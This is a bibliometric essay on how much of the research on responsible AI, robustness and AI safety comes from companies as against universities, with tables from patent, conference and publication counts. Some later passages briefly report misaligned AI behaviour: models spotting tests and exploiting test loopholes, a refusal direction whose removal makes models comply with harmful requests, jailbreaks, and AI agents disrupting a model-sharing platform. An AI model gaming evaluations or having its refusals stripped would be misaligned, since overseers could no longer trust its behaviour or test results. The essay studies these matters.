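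*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, by Ahmed, Das, Martin and colleagues, contains the largest test of this. The team used a database of 32,698,465 citations from 2.9 million American patents, granted between 1947 and 2022, to 5.2 million scientific publications. They matched the citations to two collections of papers from 2010 to 2022, 683,390 with company authors and 5,296,547 with university authors. They then repeated the analysis with only the 141,770 AI patents granted between 1985 and 2018. The table gives the number of different papers that the patents cited.

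| Papers cited | With company authors | With university authors |
|---|---|---|
| **All patents** | | |
| Responsible AI | 88 | 396 |
| Other AI | 7,532 | 15,236 |
| Other subjects | 26,970 | 140,508 |
| **AI patents only** | | |
| Responsible AI | 3 | 17 |
| Other AI | 1,438 | 1,949 |
| Other subjects | 908 | 2,541 |

Patents cited 86 other AI papers by company authors for every one on responsible AI. For university papers, the ratio was 38 to one. In all, 246 patents cited the 88 company papers on responsible AI, and 983 cited the 396 university papers. IBM, Microsoft and Google owned the most of these patents and are also the companies that publish most on responsible AI. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that doing research helps a company use other people's research.

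Responsible AI is a small part of AI, so these ratios don't show that patents cite its papers unusually rarely. A fairer measure is the proportion of its papers that patents cite. The study doesn't give this, and a rough estimate depends heavily on which papers count. The keyword search found 30,326 responsible-AI papers with university authors. If that is the right total, patents cited 1.3% of them, less than half the 2.9% for university papers on all subjects. But the team's classifier found only 10,408 university-only papers, and with that total the figure could be as high as 3.8%, which is above average.

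Another problem is that the AI patents in this dataset stop in 2018, the year FAccT and AIES held their first conferences, so they could hardly have cited papers from either. Septiandri and colleagues estimated that responsible-AI papers take more than eight years on average to reach a patent. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may hide some influence, but point out that AI patents do cite recent papers on other subjects. They also accept that companies can't patent every useful idea. Patent citations would miss, for example, AI Fairness 360, a free IBM toolkit that draws on fairness research and offers more than 70 ways to measure fairness, and the office Salesforce set up for the ethical use of its products.

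The smaller study, by Septiandri and colleagues at Nokia, reported results for fairness and privacy separately. American patents had cited 27 of 557 fairness papers (4.8%) and 40 of 538 privacy papers (7.4%). This fits with companies publishing a larger share of privacy papers than of fairness papers, but a difference of 13 papers could easily be chance. The sample also left out papers with few citations, which probably raised both percentages. Neither patent study reported separate results for adversarial robustness. Septiandri and colleagues dropped "robustness" from their search terms because AI researchers use the word so loosely.

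If the research seldom feeds into products, companies must have other reasons to publish it. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2026 patent analysis by two of them and Francisco Polidoro, which suggests companies' responsible-AI papers may serve "regulatory or reputational functions". A company could point to its papers when a regulator or journalist asks whether it takes fairness seriously. Papers on explanation may have a more direct use, because some regulations would require companies to explain automated decisions.

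Other researchers describe similar motives. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists reputation, regulation and usefulness as companies' main incentives to study safe AI, and notes that each may favour different topics. Ahmed and Jia (2024) add recruitment in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*. They collected the responsible-AI principles of more than 8,700 firms and argue that firms commit to such principles partly because they compete for AI scientists, many of whom care about the subject. But a public commitment costs much less than a research programme, so this motive needn't produce many papers.

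A company that publishes for its reputation needs only a few prominent papers. Company authors are well represented among the most-cited fairness papers, which fits this explanation, but the evidence is weak because papers from well-known companies attract citations anyway.

Weak incentives are the only explanation for companies' low share of papers that has some support in all three fields. In fairness, companies concentrated on technical questions, which are closer to their products. Most organisations in the Microsoft interviews had little interest in adversarial examples. In privacy, Google turned federated learning into a product early and published heavily on it. Most of this evidence is indirect, and nobody has shown that a company published less in one of these fields because it expected to gain less.

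### More universities, growing faster

Companies can publish more papers every year without raising their share of a field if universities' output grows as fast, as happened with AI preprints between 2021 and 2025.

The number of universities matters at least as much as their growth. In Hao and colleagues' sample of foundation-model papers, companies wrote an average of 8.7 papers each, and universities and other academic institutions wrote 7.9. Academic institutions wrote more than three times as many papers in total because there were 611 of them and only 163 companies.

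Robustness provides the best evidence for the effect of growth, because its output has shifted from the United States, where companies write a larger share of AI papers, towards China and India. Besiroglu and colleagues add that the computing gap may be smaller in China, where government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence provide money and computing power for large models. Chinese academics may therefore have found it easier to keep up in costly fields too.

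American universities have also had more money to spend. Allen and Taufer surveyed 57 computing departments that award doctorates and found that median research spending rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. The growth may not last for most departments, since spending at the poorest quarter barely changed in the latest year and the National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year.

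Growth can't explain why companies publish a smaller share of fairness papers than of papers at general conferences, because their share was already smaller in 2018, when FAccT and AIES began, and it barely changed afterwards. Where faster growth does explain part of a gap, it doesn't explain why universities expanded in that field and companies did not.

### Telling the explanations apart

Universities write most AI papers of any kind, largely because costs are low and there are so many universities. The most likely reasons for the extra gap in fairness are the researchers from other departments and companies' weak incentives to publish, but we can't clearly separate their effects using the published counts. Both reasons would lead us to expect companies to write little about law, discrimination or policing.

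The share of responsible-AI papers with company authors at general AI conferences could help to separate these explanations, because few authors there are lawyers or sociologists. Ahmed and colleagues identified such papers at ten of these conferences. If about a third have a company author, as other papers there do, the gap at FAccT probably comes from the other departments. If only a fifth do, computer scientists at companies are avoiding the subject too, and weak incentives become a more likely explanation. The study plots the share as a fractional count, which can't be compared directly with a third or a fifth because those figures include any paper with at least one company author. The trend is slight evidence for weak incentives, since the share stayed about the same in recent years while companies' share of conventional AI research grew.

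It is also hard to tell whether companies published little because the research needs independence or because they had weak incentives to do it. A company that suppresses embarrassing results publishes as little as one that never looks for them, and paper counts leave out the internal work, which is the only place the difference would show.

Research on attacks against chatbots could show whether low costs or exact definitions protect the universities' share of papers, because these attacks are cheap to carry out but hard to judge. If low costs protect it, universities should write most of the papers on these attacks, and if exact definitions do, companies' share should have grown. Counting the papers by sector would settle which explanation is right.

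## Does alignment research show the same mix?

If alignment research follows the three older fields, between a fifth and a third of alignment papers at machine-learning conferences should have a company author. The lower figure comes from fairness research at its specialist conferences and the upper one from federated learning. Perhaps 30% of robustness papers at the general conferences have a company author. In the worldwide literature, the company share should be lower, at roughly 5% to 15%, based on estimates for robustness (under a tenth) and responsible AI (15% or less).

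The older fields also suggest that as alignment research grows, the company share will stay about the same, and that company papers will get more citations than university papers. A company share above half, or a steep rise in it, would contradict the first prediction. If language-model research is the better guide, the share should be higher, closer to the 44% in the EMNLP 2022 sample.

Nobody seems to have counted company authors across all alignment research. Three published counts cover AI safety as a whole, but each defines it differently. In these counts, the company share of papers was about 3%, at most 10% and 33%.

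### Safety papers at three conferences

A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class covers risks from the most advanced models and from models that pursue the wrong goals, not bias or ordinary errors. It has 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total.

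Three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, so a share calculated over the whole period mostly reflects those two years. The three conferences accepted nine safety papers in 2019 and 744 in 2025. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999, or 8.3% of their papers.

The language model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics. The largest are interpretability (657 papers), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Robustness and red-teaming make up a quarter of the safety papers. Adversarial robustness is therefore both one of the three fields used to make the prediction and part of the field being predicted, and this overlap alone would produce some agreement between the two.

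To find out who wrote the papers, the team listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and searched for their names on each paper's first page and in its acknowledgements. A language model then checked whether an author worked at the organisation or the paper only thanked or mentioned it. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with full text available had a confirmed tie to at least one listed organisation, programme or funder.

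Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has an author on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. These add up to 232, or 10% of all the safety papers, though the share would be lower if some papers have authors from more than one of the three. The team also estimates that its search missed around 10% of affiliations, which would raise the 10% share to about 11%.

The developers' share is even smaller when papers are counted by lead organisation. DeepMind led 42 papers, two in five of those its staff worked on. It ranked third, behind MATS (48), a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers to safety research with mentors, and Mila (46), an academic AI institute in Montreal. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore led at most 42 each, so the three developers led at most 126 papers, about 5%. The count favours MATS and Mila over the companies, though. The team credited MATS even when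 only the acknowledgements named it, and credited Mila with some papers that its members had just co-written or supervised, whereas a company got credit only for papers it led.

None of these figures is the total company share. The list covers only organisations with a known connection to safety, so a paper from a bank or chip maker that isn't on it is counted among the roughly 1,700 papers with no confirmed tie, along with papers from ordinary university departments. If a third of the 2,328 papers had a company author, as is usual at such conferences, that would be 776 papers, and at least 544 of them would have to come from firms other than the three developers. This is quite possible, because each of the ten general conferences that Ahmed and colleagues studied had papers from more than 250 firms. A 10% share for the three developers is compatible with a total company share of 15% or 35%.

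### Five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six universities. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind (combined with the rest of Google), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington. A peer-reviewed version with the same sample appeared in *IEEE Access* in 2026.

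The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly on language models, from January 2020 to March 2025. Most came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so the team added research, including blog posts, from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. It didn't do the same for Meta, so its count of Meta's research is probably too low.

A search for about two dozen words, including "safety", "privacy", "bias" and "testing", kept roughly half of the papers. A language model then reviewed those and kept about a third as safety papers, leaving 1,178. The definition of safety covers a product's whole life and includes ethics, privacy, security and policy, so it is much wider than the one in the conference classification.

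| Papers | Universities | Companies | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | 795 | 383 | 32.5% |
| Other generative AI | 6,104 | 2,157 | 26.1% |
| Safety and reliability, fractional count | 438 | 255 | 36.8% |
| Other generative AI, fractional count | 3,140 | 1,272 | 28.8% |

Strauss and colleagues label the second and fourth rows "All Generative AI", but these rows leave out the safety papers. The first two rows add up to the whole sample (1,178 + 8,261 = 9,439). In the fractional rows, the universities' 438 and 3,140 likewise add up to 3,578, which the paper gives elsewhere as the universities' total for all generative AI.

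Companies wrote a larger share of the safety papers than of the other papers, by six percentage points in the plain count and eight in the fractional count. In the fractional count, safety makes up 17% of the companies' research and 12% of the universities'. The pattern is reversed in responsible AI, where the leading firms devoted a smaller share of their research to the subject than the leading universities did.

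The treatment of joint papers is a weak point. The two columns add up to the number of papers, so papers with authors in both groups weren't counted twice. Strauss and colleagues report "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the groups, which is surprising because more than a quarter of AI preprints have both company and university authors. If the method credited some joint papers to the universities alone, the share of papers with at least one company author would be above 32.5%.

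The choice of institutions is a more serious limit. The sample includes five of the world's largest corporate publishers of AI research but only six of several hundred universities. Adding six more universities that each published half as much would bring in about 400 more safety papers and cut the company share from 33% to 24%. Adding more companies would raise it again, but few companies publish on this scale. Because the 33% compares two small groups at the top of the field, it is good evidence that the large developers lean towards safety but a poor estimate of their share of the field's papers.

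### English-language articles worldwide

ETO, the Georgetown observatory that also counted articles on adversarial robustness, has the broadest figures. It defines AI safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes adversarial attacks, explanation, bias, testing, alignment with human values and user training, but not most privacy research or purely theoretical arguments about ethics.

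ETO's analysts labelled a sample of articles by hand, then wrote simple rules, many of them keyword searches, and kept those whose flags were correct at least 74% of the time. They used the rules to roughly label a much larger set of articles, and a classifier trained on those labels sorted the rest. ETO describes its numbers as estimates and its definition as deliberately broad.

American authors appear on 11,829 (21%) of the roughly 56,000 articles from 2019 to 2024. Among companies, Google has the most articles (363), followed by Microsoft (326), IBM (241), Amazon (194) and Tencent (162). The top ten companies have 1,787 articles in total, or 3.2%, and slightly fewer if some articles have authors from two of them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten. Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and appliances, is eighth, which shows that the definition includes a lot of ordinary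 product reliability research.

As with robustness, smaller firms must add to this share, but not enough to bring it to a third. Baidu, in tenth place, has 76 articles. It would take about 50 more firms with that many articles to bring companies' share to 10%, and about 240 to bring it to 36%.

Missing data could also make the company figure too low, because some articles lack information about their authors' employers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that 30% of about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or 13,500, had American authors. The newer figures include fewer American articles for a period that starts and ends a year later, although ETO reports that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO must have changed its data or methods between the two analyses. But even if half of the 56,000 articles lacked employer information, the ten companies would have only about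 6% of the rest.

These figures allow the fairest comparison with one of the older fields, because ETO counted safety and robustness articles in the same way over the same years. Ten companies have 3.2% of the safety articles and 2.5% of the robustness articles. The ten organisations with the most safety articles include two companies, Google and Microsoft, while the top ten in robustness are all universities and state academies. Companies are therefore only slightly more prominent in safety. Some of the difference probably comes from geography, since China has 12% of the safety articles and 27% of the robustness articles, and the companies that publish most are American.

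### Why the figures run from 3% to 33%

| Count | What counts as safety | Papers | Company papers | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2019–2024 | Broad, including robustness, bias and explanation | about 56,000 | at most 1,787, from ten companies | about 3% |
| Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Narrow, advanced or misaligned models | 2,328 | at most 232, from three developers | at most 10% |
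| Strauss and colleagues, 2020 to March 2025 | Broad, but only generative AI | 1,178, from 11 institutions | 383, from five companies | 33% |

Most of the spread comes from which institutions are in the sample. In ETO's data, Google and Microsoft together have 689 safety articles, and Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley have 1,955. A study that used the same definition of safety and the same way of counting, but included only these six institutions, would leave out the other 53,000 or so articles and put the company share at 26%.

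In the other direction, two of the counts understate the company share by an unknown amount because they credit only a handful of named firms. The two biggest firms in ETO's data supply 39% of the top ten's articles, so under a broad definition, looking at one or two famous laboratories misses most of the corporate work. Under a narrow definition, the developers may supply a larger share of that work, because a car-parts maker has less reason to study whether a chatbot will deceive its users.

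The company share also depends on how the field is defined. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) is a network analysis of 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve machine-learning and language conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that the two literatures hardly connect, with 83.1% homophily, a measure of how much links stay within one group. Counting both under one label averages two communities, and universities are especially dominant in one of them. Moving fairness papers in or out of "safety" would therefore change the company share.

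The counting rule matters least here, though it can more than double a single company's share. DeepMind has 4.6% of the conference papers if a paper counts for every organisation with an author on it, and 1.8% if it counts only for the lead organisation.

On the first part of the prediction, companies are a minority in all three counts. The estimate for the worldwide literature is at the bottom of the predicted 5% to 15%. The prediction of a fifth to a third at the conferences remains untested, because the 10% for three developers is a rough minimum and the share for all companies could easily be in that range. Recording every employer on the 2,328 papers would settle the question, as Ahmed and colleagues did for fairness.

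### Has the company share changed?

The prediction of a flat share is harder to check, because none of the three counts includes the company share of safety papers year by year. The conference classification comes closest. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to an organisation or funder on the team's list. Between 2019 and 2025, roughly 450 of 1,350 papers did, about a third. In 2026 it was 150 of the 954 papers with full text, or 16%, so the share seems to have halved while the number of papers with such ties kept rising.

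Many of these ties don't involve companies. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, funded work on 120 of the papers, more than ten times as many as any other philanthropic funder on the list. The list may also be out of date because the field is growing fast, in which case new organisations would be counted as outsiders. Still, the developers are on the list, and they are unlikely to have kept pace with a literature that grew a hundredfold in seven years. The team thinks most of the growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations.

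Between 2019 and 2024, the yearly number of safety articles in ETO's data rose by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India, which started from a very low base. As in robustness, this shift away from the United States probably lowers the companies' share.

Strauss and colleagues also found signs that several institutions, including the University of Washington and Berkeley, published less on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and that the drop was especially steep at Google DeepMind. Within the companies' safety research, work on alignment and testing grew fast.

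A flat or falling share is therefore more likely than a rising one. That would match the older fields, but the evidence is indirect.

### The citation weight of company papers

Company papers are cited far more in alignment and safety than university papers, as predicted, and the gap is wider than in fairness or robustness. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have many more citations for safety work than any of the six universities in the sample of Strauss and colleagues, even by fractional count. Companies also lead in generative AI as a whole, where the sample's five companies have about 120,000 citations from 1,527 papers by fractional count, compared with about 79,000 from 3,578 papers for the six universities.

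A few laboratories account for most of the companies' citation lead. OpenAI's 64 papers average 278 citations each and Anthropic's 62 average 131, but Microsoft's 369 average 32, just above the University of Washington's 30. Strauss and colleagues also tested whether the companies' choice of topics explained the lead. With the topic held constant, a company paper had about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with 2% or less for a university paper.

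The data understate OpenAI's citations. The paper by Ouyang and colleagues on training models with human feedback has only OpenAI authors and about 13,000 citations, but the sample contains an earlier version with no citations recorded. Including those citations would raise OpenAI's total from about 17,700 to almost 31,000. Since one missing paper can change the company average this much, that average is a poor guide to a typical company paper.

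ETO's figures show the same concentration in a broader field. Safety articles from the ten leading companies average about 97 citations each, compared with about 66 for those from the eight universities and academies with the most articles. Google's articles average 200, and without them the companies' average drops to 71, close to the universities'. Google has 119 articles among the most-cited tenth, a third of its output. Tsinghua University has more articles in that tenth than any other organisation, but they make up a quarter of its output.

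Strauss and colleagues write that corporations carry out "the vast preponderance of AI research", but companies wrote only 27% of the papers in their sample, even though it includes few universities. Their conclusion that a few companies now drive the research agenda has better support, though citations are an imperfect measure of who sets an agenda. A paper that introduces a widely used model is cited by people who use the model, whatever they think of its ideas. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that universities often develop the concepts that companies later refine.

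### What companies study

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by three researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the most detailed picture of which topics the developers study. It covers 80 papers by Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there, so the total is close to a count by lead organisation. The study has no papers from outside the three companies, so it can't show their share of the field.

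It can show how their mix of topics differs from everyone's. The conference classification uses different categories and covers more years, so the match is only rough.

| Topic | 80 papers by three developers | 2,328 conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, alignment training and oversight | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness and red-teaming | 13% | 25% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% | 2% |
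| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0% | 0.4% |
| Model organisms (models made to misbehave for study) | 1% | 0.2% |

The developers put more of their effort into human feedback, which makes a chatbot more useful as well as safer. They also did more testing for dangerous capabilities, partly because the mapping's category is wider. They did less on attacks, which university researchers can study cheaply. Hardly anyone in either sample wrote about control or model organisms. The mapping found no company papers on safety when several AI systems interact, while the conferences had 45. Its researchers expected companies to gain little from this work in future.

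Strauss and colleagues found a similar pattern when they searched for papers on particular risks. By their fractional count, companies wrote 30% of the generative-AI papers, but only 15% of those on medicine (9 of 62) and 13% of those on misinformation (8 of 61). Companies wrote 46% of the papers on accuracy (24 of 52), which covers invented facts and coding errors. This difference could arise because companies need accurate chatbots to have a good product and have weaker incentives to study the other risks. It could also arise because universities have medical schools and communication departments. The numbers are small, and a keyword search can miss papers that use other terms.

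The clearest divide is in research on ethics and bias, which Strauss and colleagues write "now only receives attention from academic researchers". "Only" is probably too strong, because their chart of paper numbers leaves out any category in which an institution has fewer than ten papers. They also assigned each paper to just one category, so a company paper on reducing bias through training might count as alignment, and they note that companies increasingly treat bias as a matter of a model's personality. Still, the divide is consistent with the evidence from fairness conferences, where companies also wrote less about social questions. Companies' preference for technical topics lowers their share of fields that consist largely of law and ethics and raises it in mostly technical fields.

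### Who works with whom

*What holds AI safety together?*, by social science doctoral students, maps co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The students chose the papers by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, starting from landmark papers and checking them against reading lists. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have the most papers, but they rank well below elite universities in eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for institutions whose partners are well connected. The students conclude that the companies mostly work among themselves.

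The conference classification suggests more collaboration with outside researchers, at least for DeepMind, which led only 42 of the 107 papers it took part in. Both findings could be true if the developers write their best-known papers alone and their staff also advise or join projects that others lead, because a canon would contain mostly the best-known papers.

People with more than one affiliation across the 200 papers connect the sectors. They are under 10% of all authors but more than 60% of the quarter who most often lie on the shortest path between two others in the network. Most are mid-career researchers who moved between universities and companies, so a paper's sector depends partly on when its author changed jobs.

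Commenters criticised the sample as small and shaped by the tastes of a few communities. One pointed out that MATS alone lists about 185 papers, and that including such collections would raise the total to perhaps 400 or 500. He also suggested that universities might look so central because of fellowship programmes, whose mentors come from other institutions. The students agreed that this could be an artefact, because fellows may list the university where they are studying. For example, a paper that a doctoral student works on over a summer with a mentor from Anthropic can be counted as university research.

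## Where does the comparison with alignment fail?

The three older fields suggest that between a fifth and a third of alignment papers at machine-learning conferences have a company author. This range could be wrong because alignment research differs from those fields in several ways. Some differences would raise the company share, and others would lower it or make it harder to measure.

### The choice of cases

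The reference class includes adversarial robustness, fairness and privacy because people believed that universities had continued to publish most of the papers in those fields. Choosing cases by their outcome biases the prediction for alignment toward the same outcome. Similarly, anyone who judged a new restaurant's chances from three restaurants that had lasted ten years would be too hopeful.

Adding fields in which companies did better would fix this. Training large language models is the obvious one, since companies build nearly all the notable models, but the prediction is about papers rather than models. The highest published company share for language research is 44%, from a sample of 100 EMNLP 2022 papers, which gives a sampling error of about ten points either way. Speech recognition may be another such field, but including it would require a count of its papers by sector.

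If companies have an author on 20% of fairness papers, 30% of robustness papers and 35% of privacy papers, the average company share is 28%. Adding a fourth field at 44% raises the average to 32% and widens the range from 20–35% to 20–44%. No fourth field could raise the average to 50%, because it would need a company share of 115%. Two extra fields could do it only if their company shares averaged more than 80%.

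Someone who sees alignment as a branch of language-model research could reasonably use the 44% alone, although Hao and colleagues found that universities lead most papers even on foundation models.

The bias is also smaller than it looks, because fairness is the only field that clearly stayed in universities. Better-chosen cases would probably raise the prediction by a few points, or by about 15 if language research were the only case.

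### Papers that belong to both

Some papers in the older fields are also alignment or safety papers. In the 2026 conference classification, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a quarter of the safety papers are on adversarial robustness or red-teaming.

This overlap makes the prediction look more accurate than it is. If companies appear on 30% of the robustness and red-teaming papers and on 50% of the other safety papers, they appear on 45% of all safety papers, which is closer to the prediction than 50%. Leaving out the robustness and red-teaming papers would remove the overlap and still leave 1,744 papers. The overlap probably distorts the early years most, because robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, before interpretability overtook it in 2023.

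Fairness overlaps with safety much less. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* searched for papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check the matches. Only 609 of the 6,442 papers kept matched both lists, which is 17% of those with a safety keyword. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers. It used a language model to score how far each paper dealt with the other field, and 95.4% fell into the group that hardly did.

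Fairness is therefore the most independent of the three cases, but probably also the least like alignment, because so much of it is law and social science. Robustness is more like alignment, partly because many robustness papers count as alignment or safety research.

The boundary between alignment and fairness or privacy research is also moving. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to reduce ten common failures in language models, two of which were social bias and privacy violations. If companies come to treat these as alignment problems, some papers that would once have counted as fairness or privacy research will count as alignment.

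Which robustness papers count as safety research may even depend on who wrote them. A commenter on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of research on the safety of very advanced AI, complained that it included AugMix, a robustness paper with DeepMind co-authors, but left out Common Corruptions, a robustness paper with no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations. The commenter admitted to being biased, and this is only one example, but a list that regularly left out such papers would overstate companies' share of safety research.

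### Questions that need the newest models

Some failures appear only in the newest models, and some can be explained only by people who know how a model was trained. A university can't study these without the developer's help.

In its 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, for example, Anthropic found that a pattern it calls biased reasoning had become less common across its production models over time. It suspected that newer training environments were responsible and gave some evidence, but could not identify a single root cause. Outsiders could compare the released models, but they don't know how the training environments changed between them. Anthropic's own pre-release tests had also failed to reveal such severe misalignment.

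Testing a model from outside may be getting less informative too. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers face this problem too, but they can also look at how a model behaves during training and in use.

Many alignment questions don't need such access. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied chat models whose weights anyone can download. They found that one direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request, so removing that direction makes the model comply with harmful requests. Arditi, the first author, was an independent researcher. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues later used this finding in their methods for resisting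 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

Chen and colleagues also give evidence that researchers can use small models in place of larger ones, at least for familiar failures. The agents developed their methods on open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters, and the best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In separate runs, agents reduced all ten failures together on an open model with 72 billion parameters. A university could have done the same experiments. But Chen and colleagues warn that some failures are too rare or too minor in weak models for anyone to have built a test, and that others may appear only when an agent works for days.

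The topics most likely to need a developer's access are still small. The conference classification has 156 papers on dangerous-capability tests, scheming and deception, monitoring, control and model organisms, or 7% of the total. If all 156 had a company author, and 30% of all other safety papers did too, the overall share would be only 35%. These topics' effect on the overall share could grow, because research on dangerous-capability tests, scheming and monitoring has been growing from almost nothing.

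### Alignment as product development

Companies seem to have had weak incentives to publish on fairness because the research seldom fed into their products. But some alignment methods, such as training on human feedback, improve products, so companies would work on them even if they didn't care about safety.

Several of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied would annoy paying customers. These include making claims that a source doesn't support, answering confidently without knowing the answer, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The team also rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. In runs on larger models, they rejected methods that made a model refuse more harmless requests.

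Companies can also save money by finding cheaper alignment methods. Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons between answers to train Llama 2-Chat. The best method the agents found for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 needed about 2,400 examples, although it addressed only the ten failures. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the method was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's usual procedure.

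The papers that companies publish fit this explanation. Strauss and colleagues found that corporate research increasingly concentrates on alignment and testing before release, and pays less attention than it used to to problems that arise in use. Alignment training and scalable oversight (supervising models whose work is hard for people to check) make up 27% of the conference safety papers. If companies had an author on half of these and on 30% of the rest, they would have an author on 35% of all the safety papers.

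The incentive covers only the part of alignment where a safer model is also more useful. *Mind the Gap!* points out that safety and usefulness can conflict, and argues that market forces strongly favour usefulness. A company gains less from research on refusing profitable requests, or on controlling models that may be working against their users.

Commercial value can also lead companies to keep a method secret. In *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche*, an Italian news article, Grasso (2026) reports that several people in the industry think companies gain little by revealing a technical advance in AI. A drug company can publish a discovery and protect it with a patent. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and patented part of it, yet the whole industry has used it for free. Alignment methods that improve products may therefore raise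 companies' share of the research more than their share of the papers.

### Unpublished and self-published research

Google and OpenAI were already restricting publication in 2023. FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reports that Google had decided to release AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in its products. It cites a Washington Post report based on people familiar with the meeting where Google announced the policy. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told The Verge that the company had been "wrong" to share its research so openly.

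Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules further. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Both accounts rely on the Financial Times story, which used former employees as sources. Still, a paper on the weaknesses of a commercial model is often a safety paper, so rules like these could easily affect alignment research.

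The newest figures come from a July 2026 preprint by John Ioannidis and his team at Stanford, who examined 317 private AI companies worth more than a billion dollars and counted a paper only if a company researcher was its first or last author. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of the companies had never led a paper. Together, the 317 companies led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published in 2025, or about 0.1%. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had five or more papers that met this rule.

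These figures are a poor guide to companies as a whole, because they leave out Google, Microsoft, Meta and every other listed company. They don't show a retreat from publishing either. Grasso counts 2,077 papers from the group since 1998, and if both totals were counted the same way, 46% of those papers appeared in 2025. Chinese companies published more steadily than American ones.

Many companies now describe their work in blog posts and technical reports instead of conference papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and that its latest research often appears as preprints and blog posts. They therefore added papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers to their collection. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* counted 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in DeepMind's index, which starts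 in 2023. Anthropic also has a separate blog for alignment research, including studies of how teams of AI agents behave. The conference classification includes this work only if ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS also accepted it.

Counting self-published work could change the company share a lot. If a conference has 100 safety papers, 30 of them with a company author, adding 25 reports from company websites raises the company share from 30% to 44%. But universities also have papers that never reach a conference, since these three accept 20% to 30% of submissions. Adding 58 university preprints would bring the company share back to 30%. Nobody seems to know the real ratio of self-published company reports to university preprints.

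Tighter publication rules lower the company share of papers, even when companies do as much of the research as before.

Company rules can also affect papers by outsiders. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* ("Control instead of safety"), Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a say in what independent evaluators publish about their models. Anthropic said it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, although the evaluators choose their own methods and write their own conclusions. OpenAI said it usually removes confidential information but doesn't demand full control of the text.

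OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on an incident in which AI agents had disrupted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The researchers said the main conclusions had stayed the same. More than 200 scientists and researchers signed an open letter calling for fully independent evaluations and wider access to models. If companies' rules on access and publication discourage outsiders from studying the newest models, companies' share of the papers on those models will rise.

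### Nonprofits, fellowships and government institutes

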